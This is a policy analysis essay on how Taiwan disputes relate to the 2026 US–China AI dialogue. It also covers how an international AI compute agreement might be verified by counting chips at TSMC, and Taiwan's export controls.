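The leaders met again on November 19 at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting of about an hour, despite new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also just resigned. Beijing did not cancel or downgrade the meeting over either. Xi went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

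According to the Chinese account quoted by ABC News, Xi suggested AI as an area for cooperation and said the United States "must keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan. If the translation is accurate, the word "keep" implies that Xi was fairly satisfied with what Trump was doing, which at that point included holding back the weapons. Earlier the same day, Taiwan's government said the island was not the focus of the talks, Outlook India reported.

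The talks produced little on AI, and most of it was verbal. Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 position on nuclear weapons, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

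It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held the session due by the end of November, since neither government appears to have announced one. Officials may have met quietly, counted the discussion in Shenzhen as the session, or let the date slip. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.

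### Whether Taiwan disputes interrupted AI talks

The table sets the main disputes over Taiwan beside what happened to AI talks and other contacts.

| Period | Dispute over Taiwan | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April–May 2024 | US provides $2 billion for Taiwan to buy weapons | AI talks go ahead in Geneva |
| June–July 2024 | US announces $660 million of arms sales | China halts nuclear arms-control talks |
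| October–November 2024 | US approves about $2 billion of arms sales | Leaders agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | US announces an $11 billion package | China holds military drills; no regular AI talks to interrupt |
| May 2026 | China objects to a $14 billion package, and Trump holds it | Leaders agree to AI talks; China reportedly delays a Pentagon visit |
| September 2026 | China reportedly threatens to cancel the summit over new sales | US holds the package; the summit launches an AI dialogue |
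| November 2026 | Package still on hold | Leaders discuss AI; no announced session of the dialogue |

Beijing did not publicly suspend AI talks because of Taiwan in any of these cases, and Washington never did so over Chinese military exercises. This counts against the strict version of the claim that the two issues are inseparable. The two governments have kept them apart several times, including when Beijing was penalizing the United States in other talks.

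It is harder to tell why the two governments did not hold a second round in 2024, after Geneva. The dispute that ended the nuclear talks could have contributed without anyone saying so, but there are other explanations, such as the American election. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the Geneva meeting stalled and that future delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts.

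The AI talks have also never coincided with a big arms sale. The largest package that overlapped with them was worth about $2 billion, a seventh of the $14 billion package now at the White House. The $11 billion package came when there was no dialogue to suspend. Approval of the $14 billion package would be a much better test of whether the talks can continue despite a big sale, especially if Beijing then treated the AI talks differently from trade and military meetings.

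Beijing's past behavior gives some reason to expect at least a temporary disruption, since it stopped nuclear talks over sales about a twentieth as large. But it seems to value the AI talks more than it valued the nuclear talks. China was the first to formally announce the dialogue in May, and it gains some prestige from appearing as one of two AI powers that settle things between themselves.

### What Washington gave up on Taiwan

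Beijing gained something on Taiwan in 2026, because the $14 billion package never advanced. It is much less clear that Beijing got this in exchange for AI talks.

Soon after the May summit, the Global Taiwan Institute offered two explanations for the hold. Trump might be using the weapons as a bargaining chip, most likely for trade concessions such as Chinese purchases of American goods, or he might only be avoiding friction with China while he negotiated over trade and technology. The institute said that approval within one or two months would support the view that the hold was a short-term gesture, while a longer delay would suggest real bargaining.

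Six months later the package was still on hold, so by this test Trump was bargaining. But the test was designed around one summit, and there were three, with a fourth due in December. Each new meeting gave Trump another reason to avoid angering Xi. In September, Ma Chun-wei, a professor at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told Wu that neither government wanted to break things off with two more summits scheduled for the year, and that the Taiwan issue would be put aside temporarily. On this view, the long hold was a series of short pauses. If the package is still on hold well after the December meeting, with no new summit approaching, the bargaining explanation will look stronger.

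Trump has given other reasons. Asked about the weapons in May, he said the last thing the United States needed was a war 9,500 miles away. The United States was already fighting a war in Iran at the time. Rubio said in September that military sales to any country require the same careful consideration.

No official has publicly described the hold as a concession made in exchange for an AI agreement. The reported Chinese threat concerned the whole summit, which also covered tariffs and Iran. If AI had not been on the agenda, Beijing would probably have made the same demand, and Trump would probably have met it.

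Taiwan can still affect AI talks indirectly, through the leaders' meetings, regardless of where TSMC makes its chips. The AI dialogue was one product of a summit that Beijing reportedly threatened to cancel over Taiwan. If Trump had approved the weapons in mid-September and Xi had stayed home, the dialogue's launch would probably have been delayed too.

Washington did not change its formal position on Taiwan, and Chinese state media reported that Trump kept to the usual American wording on independence in Shenzhen. American officials often point out that he has approved more weapons for Taiwan than any earlier president. Delaying weapons is a smaller concession than changing policy, and Trump can reverse the delay in a day. But if a weapon arrives a year late, Taiwan's defense is weaker for that year.

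### Chips as a dispute rather than a shared interest

If the shared-interest claim is right, the two governments should treat the supply of Taiwanese chips as something both want to protect. Nothing in their published accounts of the three summits seems to show this. The accounts either present chips as a dispute over exports or don't mention them.

Trump and Xi do name common interests, including in shipping. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke of their mutual interest in keeping energy flowing through the Strait of Hormuz. In September they agreed to oppose tolls on international waterways, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They have made no similar statement about chips moving through the Taiwan Strait. Beijing considers Taiwan an internal matter and would be reluctant to sign one, because it would give Washington a recognized stake in what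 happens there.

Officials could share an interest without announcing it, and they may have said more in private. But if concern about the chip supply had been an important reason to start the AI dialogue, some sign of it would probably be public by now, given how freely Trump talks about other matters. The published texts give a simpler motive, that both governments worry about AI incidents and misuse.

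Chip controls did not stop the AI talks either. The leaders agreed to the talks in May without discussing the controls. They launched the dialogue in September with technology competition unresolved, as ChinaFile notes, and talked about AI in November amid the new friction. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both governments might want to start with something easy. Talks about AI risk are also fairly easy as long as the two sides are only exchanging views.

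### Hsiao's case that the issues are converging

In a September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao made the most direct argument that AI and Taiwan are becoming harder to separate. She starts from the premise that AI has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, since Xi has tied his personal legacy to gaining the island regardless of AI. American AI companies depend on many suppliers there. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, and AMD's competing system, Helios, also depends on Taiwanese firms. OpenAI has chosen TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first custom chip.

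Hsiao then argues that China is catching up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, which alarmed Washington and Wall Street, and most people now measure the American lead in months. As the lead shrinks, an interruption in the hardware supply could matter more, because even a short one might erase the lead. She concludes that the AI competition and Taiwan will become harder to separate, and that Washington should stress its stake in Taiwan's stability to Beijing as well as to Americans.

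The first part of her argument is convincing as an account of American interests. But a week after she published it, Trump and Xi launched the AI dialogue without resolving anything about Taiwan. Although one summit does not refute the trend she described in the AI competition, this one shows that growing dependence on Taiwan has not yet forced the two governments to negotiate over AI and Taiwan together. Trump was also withholding weapons from Taiwan when American AI companies needed the island more than ever, which a government would not do if it saw Taiwan's defense mainly as AI policy.

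Beijing would be hard to persuade, because Hsiao herself says the Chinese government expects to build its AI industry without Taiwan's chipmakers. China's other reasons for wanting peace have little to do with AI.

Telling Beijing in the AI talks that AI depends on a stable Taiwan could also backfire, because it tells Chinese officials where the United States is most vulnerable. They already know this, but hearing it from an American negotiator could encourage them to ask for something in return for stability. Trade officials or national leaders could make the same case with less risk to the AI dialogue.

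### The case for walling off AI talks

Many specialists want the two governments to keep AI talks going whatever happens elsewhere in the relationship. MacCarthy and Schonander propose doing this by limiting the talks to exchanges of technical practices on cybersecurity threats, misuse of AI to make weapons, and AI system failures. Officials would not negotiate, and they would leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. If neither government asks for concessions, neither has any to withhold. The drawback is that such talks cannot produce limits on AI, which some people think are the main reason to talk.

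Organizations in both countries support the general idea. The security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) argues for keeping AI safety channels open during wider rivalry. It worries that each government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other, and that AI could help small groups develop biological weapons. Before the May summit, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) recommended that the governments create more channels to protect the relationship from unintended escalation, including one like the regular talks between Biden's national security adviser and China's top diplomat.

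Former American officials make a more self-interested case for safety talks in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They say the talks give Washington useful insight into China's AI advances and weaknesses. If so, Washington would hurt itself by suspending the talks to punish Beijing. Beijing would presumably also hurt itself by suspending them, since it must learn something from the meetings too.

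An AI accident during a confrontation over Taiwan would be especially dangerous, since each government would be inclined to suspect the other. This gives both governments another good reason to want a channel that stays open when tensions rise, but it does not guarantee that they will keep it open. Beijing stopped nuclear talks in July 2024, even though the argument for them was at least as strong.

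In practice, the two governments have shifted AI issues from diplomats toward trade negotiators. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted, citing Reuters, that the trade teams now do most of the coordination on AI because they meet often and have a relatively stable channel. The researchers expected this to steer the AI talks toward export controls and other trade matters.

This arrangement probably makes it harder to separate AI risk from chip sales, because the same officials handle both. But it may protect the talks from disputes over Taiwan. Beijing has tended to retaliate for arms sales by suspending military and security contacts, such as the nuclear talks and Colby's trip, while the trade teams kept meeting through most of 2026. An AI dialogue run by Bessent and He might therefore survive an arms sale that would end one run by defense officials, but a new trade war could end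 it.

### Taipei's fear of a bargain

Many people in Taiwan fear that the United States will trade away some of its support for the island. Zongyuan Zoe Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* raises the broader concern that the "strategic stability" Trump and Xi agreed on in May could turn into a bargain made without consulting other countries.

Trump's interview in May gave this fear a specific basis. President Lai responded publicly that US policy was unchanged and that China was the real source of regional instability. His deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, admitted that Trump's remarks had "caused some unnecessary concern". Huang Kuo-chang, who leads the small Taiwan People's Party, wanted the government to ask Washington whether it still stood by the Six Assurances.

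Beijing was asking Trump to openly oppose Taiwanese independence. Before the summit, Cheng Li-wun, who chairs the Kuomintang, said that this would match her party's position. Some people in Taiwan could therefore support a bargain that Lai's government would see as a betrayal, which might make it easier for Washington to justify.

Trump also said in May that he would talk to Lai about the weapons. Doing so would make him the first sitting US president since 1979 to speak with a Taiwanese leader, and would infuriate Beijing. The remark reassured some people in Taipei, but it also suggested he was willing to use Taiwan as leverage in either direction.

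Taipei has since tried to sound calm. In late September the defense minister, Wellington Koo, said that Taiwan had heard of no changes to existing sales and that talks on individual deals were continuing. He also said that 66 new F-16 fighters, due in 2024, were ready for delivery. In November, Chen said that the United States understood Taiwan's defense needs very well. These officials would have good reason to say such things even if they were worried, because open doubt about American support could weaken deterrence.

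The record supports a limited version of the fear. Washington has already delayed weapons for Taiwan because it wanted good summits with Beijing, although the Taiwan Relations Act requires the president to consider only the island's needs. It has not accepted Beijing's position on sovereignty, and there is no evidence that AI talks caused the delay. A narrow AI dialogue gives Taipei little to worry about, because neither Washington nor Beijing has to give up much for it. An agreement to limit computing power would matter far more to both, and would give Beijing a stronger reason to ask for something on Taiwan in return.

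## What verification proposals would need from Taiwan's factories

A US–China agreement to limit AI development would probably need Taiwan's cooperation, because many plans for checking such an agreement start by counting AI chips at the factories that make them. The dialogue that Trump and Xi launched in September 2026 does not extend to such limits. If it ever turned to limits on computing power, negotiators would have to decide how inspectors could enter factories on an island whose government Beijing does not recognize.

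### Counting chips at the source

The idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to check whether anyone has trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules. Training the largest models takes hundreds or thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Under the proposal, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips to see whether the snapshots matched the training the owner had declared.

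A random sample works only if the inspectors have a complete list to draw from. If a company owns 100,000 chips and reports 60,000, inspectors will never sample the other 40,000. Shavit therefore proposed a directory of who owns every AI chip, starting from production. Monitors would watch the production lines, for example with continuous video of key machines, and follow the wafers and dies through each later step. If any went missing, the last company to hold them would be responsible. Once a chip reached its buyer, the directory would record its unique number under the buyer's name.

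Shavit thought the total would be fairly easy to establish, because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. Packaging seemed harder to monitor, since more companies did it. For the best AI chips, though, packaging has turned out to be the more concentrated step. Koopmanschap and Barten, in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), find that no alternative matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or yield, and argue that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible. Inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants would see most of the world's AI chips at a few sites, already joined to the memory that distinguishes them from phone chips.

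### What later proposals ask of chip factories

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of where chips are, six would track production, and three would send inspectors into chip factories.

The fullest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction on the current path. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Within 120 days, governments would have to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power. They would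 also have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

The draft requires monitoring chips from the manufacture of memory and logic dies through packaging to installation in a registered data center. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, which would run the agreement, could also cap yearly production. If Taiwan did not join, members would normally refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, so TSMC could not simply ignore the agreement.

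A lighter version relies on the factories' own records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chipmakers report their volumes, specifications and sales to an international registry. Auditors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs papers and purchases by large cloud companies. A chipmaker could then hide a shipment only if its customer falsified records too.

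Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret data centers, because few companies can make the chips, while developers are getting better at training one model across many small sites that are hard to find. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras without any new technology. Chips that report their own location would require fewer visits, but an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its position. Some of this technology is being developed anyway to fight smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites location-checking technology that Nvidia built in 2025 and a Chip Security Act that a committee of the US House of Representatives passed in March 2026.

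### How much a small counting error could hide

At the end of 2025, TSMC could package roughly 70,000 wafers a month, the midpoint of the estimates that Epoch AI uses. Suppose each wafer yields 15 finished AI chips. (This is an assumption, since the real number depends on the size of the package and how many fail.) Yearly output is then

70,000 × 12 × 15 = 12.6 million chips

If inspectors miscount by 2 percent, 252,000 chips could disappear in a year. The table shows how long those chips would take to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations if their owner could link them all together. It assumes that each chip is as powerful as two H100s, which is conservative for Nvidia's recent chips. It also uses the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, at which 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit.

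| Counting error | Chips missed in a year | Equivalent in H100s | Time to reach the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 252,000 | 504,000 | About half an hour |
| 0.5% | 63,000 | 126,000 | About 2 hours |
| 0.04% | 5,040 | 10,080 | About 28 hours |

The last row matters because satellites, by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, reliably find data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more but might miss smaller ones. To keep a year's missing chips below that number, inspectors would have to lose track of no more than one chip in 2,500. Errors would also add up from year to year.

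That accuracy is plausible because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, which an honest factory should be able to count almost exactly, whereas nuclear inspectors often have to measure powders and liquids. The obvious way to cheat is to overreport scrap. If a factory reported that 5 percent of its packages failed when only 3 percent did, it could secretly ship the difference. Scher and colleagues would therefore count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

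Inspectors could also check TSMC's chip count against shipments of high-bandwidth memory. If the three makers of this memory had shipped enough for 13 million chips and TSMC reported 12.6 million, inspectors would know to look for the other 400,000. Part of the count could therefore take place outside Taiwan.

Selling chips to a false customer is probably a bigger danger than miscounting them. At the 2025 price of an H100, 252,000 chips would be worth nearly $8 billion, and a company could hardly lose that many by accident. When Huawei obtained more than two million TSMC dies, TSMC presumably knew how many it had made but was wrong about who would end up with them. Only tracking the dies after they left the factory would have caught that.

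### Chips that a count in Taiwan would miss

A count that starts now does not cover chips already sold. Shavit conceded in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were in use, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them. The problem has grown a lot since then. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, put the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in the category for China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in, and Epoch AI's search for large data centers located only 15 percent of the chips.

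*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census of existing chips based on chipmakers' records and government registries. Nvidia's sales records would be a good start but may not show resales.

Rapid growth in computing power would make chips sold before the agreement matter less. If installed compute grows 2.5-fold a year, those chips would fall to 40 percent of the total after one year and 16 percent after two. A production cap would slow this decline. The stricter the cap, the longer untracked chips would remain a large part of the world's compute, so a stricter agreement would need a better census of them.

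A count in Taiwan would also miss the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei in mainland China. Since TSMC's AI chips go mostly to American companies, Beijing would learn far more about American compute than Washington would about Chinese compute. Washington would surely ask for inspectors at SMIC in return. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to keep secret today, so the difficulty is getting into known Chinese plants. Washington could not trade access to TSMC for access to SMIC without Taipei's agreement, because it does not own TSMC's factories.

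### Taiwan's status and the nuclear precedent

Taiwan lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and Beijing opposes any agreement that treats the island as a state. Even ordinary treaty language can therefore cause trouble. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government controls the chips "within its jurisdiction". Beijing would say that this makes China responsible for Taiwan's factories, which neither Taipei nor Washington could accept. If Taiwan signed in its own right, Beijing would probably leave the talks. An agreement without Taiwan would exclude most of the production.

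Scher and colleagues acknowledge that any AI agreement has to deal with Taiwan, and suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. They describe Taiwan as outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though it has repeatedly said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could likewise declare itself bound by an AI agreement and open its chip factories to routine and surprise inspections.

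The arrangement dates from the early 1970s and shows that Beijing can tolerate international inspectors in Taiwan when nobody calls Taiwan a state. But Beijing obviously wanted Taiwan not to have nuclear weapons, and the inspections did not restrict China. An AI agreement would restrict China too, so Beijing would have more reason to bargain over the terms. The inspections also depended on American leverage. Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons despite them, and US pressure ended the program in 1988. Washington's export controls give it similar leverage over TSMC.

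Taipei would worry most about who the inspectors worked for. Under the draft treaty, a governing council approves surprise inspections. Only the United States and China initially sit on it, and each has a veto, so Chinese officials would help decide when inspectors entered TSMC. Taiwan guards the company's secrets closely. In April 2026, a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align with US* (2026).

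Counting at the exit would reduce this risk. Under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving former missile plants, and X-ray some of them, without entering the plants. Inspectors at TSMC could similarly scan the serial numbers of finished packages without seeing how the company makes them. They would still need a way to confirm that all the chips left through that exit.

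Washington also promised in 1982 not to press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing. Pushing Taipei to accept inspections that American and Chinese officials had designed together would come close to breaking that promise. But Taipei might agree willingly if it had a say in the rules. It would have a security reason to agree if limits on AI made Beijing less afraid of an American breakthrough, and so less tempted to attack the factories.

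### Membership under another name

Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) as "Chinese Taipei". China also belongs to both. A chip agreement could similarly admit customs territories instead of states. This would suit its purpose, because members would mainly have to control what crosses their borders. Taiwan would also have a say in the agreement, which it does not have in the IAEA.

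Beijing accepted these formulas in 1991 and 2001, when it wanted to join the same organizations. But since 2017 it has kept Taiwan from attending the World Health Organization's annual assembly, even as an observer. It would probably accept "Chinese Taipei" in a new organization only if it wanted the AI agreement badly.

Taiwan has a looser role in Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure the supply chain for AI. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) lists 14 signatories as of April, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan is not among them, but in January it issued a joint statement with Washington supporting the group's declaration. American officials have hinted that it may sign later.

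A similar statement could commit Taiwan to an AI agreement without Taiwan signing the main text. Pax Silica would be poorly suited to hosting such an agreement. China is not a member, and at the group's June summit a senior American diplomat said that critical technologies must stay in the hands of trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The group could still help persuade the countries that supply chipmaking machines and memory to cooperate with a count.

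Another option is to put the duties on TSMC. A company can promise to report its output and admit auditors without anyone having to settle Taiwan's political status, and Beijing regularly deals with Taiwanese companies. TSMC already has to screen its customers under American export rules. The Taiwanese news site yam News reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department published a draft that would require licenses when a chip's designer is in China or certain other countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

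But those duties come from American law, and Beijing would not rely on reports that Washington could change or withhold, so it would need its own right to see them. Taipei would also have to let the auditors in and allow TSMC to hand over data about its customers. The least difficult arrangement is probably for TSMC to report to a technical body and for Taipei to declare that it will enforce the rules under its own law.

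### Checking data centers instead

Inspectors could avoid this problem by working only at American and Chinese data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how companies use large numbers of chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could set up the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers improve them.

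None of this requires a visit to Taiwan, but inspectors would still have to rule out undeclared data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licenses that identify each chip and its recipient, along with tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips stay where they are. Unlike the cameras, factory records can show that the list of chips is complete, at least for new chips.

Whether an agreement needs Taiwan therefore depends on how small a violation it has to catch. A rule covering only data centers with at least 100,000 chips could rely on satellite images and electricity use, because such sites are very hard to hide. Those methods would not be enough for the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s, which Scher and colleagues expect to be challenging even with full monitoring of production.

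### Taiwan's export controls

Any of these arrangements would need a Taiwanese law against shipping unregistered chips. Taiwan is developing part of such a law, though its aim is to stop smuggling to China. In June 2025 it barred its companies from dealing with Huawei and SMIC without government permission. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US".

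Those rules covered named companies, not AI chips in general. In June 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. When authorities made their first known detentions of suspected chip smugglers the month before, they had to accuse the suspects of falsifying documents instead. They suspected the group had already sent at least one batch of servers to Hong Kong through Japan.

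The government was then considering controls on the sale of AI chips above a certain processing power to all Chinese customers. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said that month that work on the legal changes had begun but needed talks with the security, science and finance authorities, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* (2026). By October the plan was to add AI servers and the latest chips to the list of controlled exports. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Kung linked the change to Taiwan's commitments in its trade deal with Washington. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reports that the ministry wants to match the US rule covering foreign products made with US technology.

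The controls were not yet in force in early December. The ministry was still reviewing them while it and the United States investigated possible smuggling, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*. A researcher quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) recommended closing gaps in Taiwan's blacklist without automatically copying every US designation. Taiwanese companies risk breaking Chinese law by obeying American law. According to yam News, a specialist at a Taipei research institute warned that Taiwanese engineers in cities such as Shanghai could face penalties or exit bans under rules that China introduced in April.

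These controls would give an AI agreement some of what it needs, including licenses, records of who bought what, and an offense that prosecutors could charge. But they apply to shipments to China, and an agreement that limited both countries would also require Taiwan to refuse chips to American companies that had reached their limit. Taiwan has little experience of this. In 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its office there, but reversed the decision after two days. Refusing American companies would be far harder, because they are Taiwan's biggest customers and the United States supplies its weapons. Washington would have to ask Taiwan to refuse those sales, and Beijing would have to believe that Taiwan would comply.

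### Reshoring, Chinese chips and the timing of an agreement

AI chips are easy to count while production is concentrated in Taiwan, but it is hard to agree on who may count them there. Moving production to the United States should make agreement easier, because Washington can admit inspectors to plants in Arizona without raising the question of Taiwan's status. Inspectors would have more plants and packaging companies to cover, but the work would be manageable. The IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities, far more than the number of plants that will package advanced AI chips even after the current expansion.

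Chinese self-reliance is a bigger threat to the count. Only Beijing can let inspectors see what SMIC makes, and losing access to foreign machines will hurt China less as Chinese companies learn to build their own. Scher and colleagues warn that supply-chain bottlenecks are likely to loosen the longer governments wait. But if China and the United States each made most of their own AI chips, Taiwan would matter less to an agreement, because each country could host the other's inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

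American packaging plants probably won't be running at scale before 2028. Until they are, an agreement would depend on Taiwan to count most new chips. Waiting for the Arizona plants would avoid some of the diplomacy, but inspectors would have to find far more chips made before the counting began. At the output in the worked example, each month of delay adds about a million of these chips.
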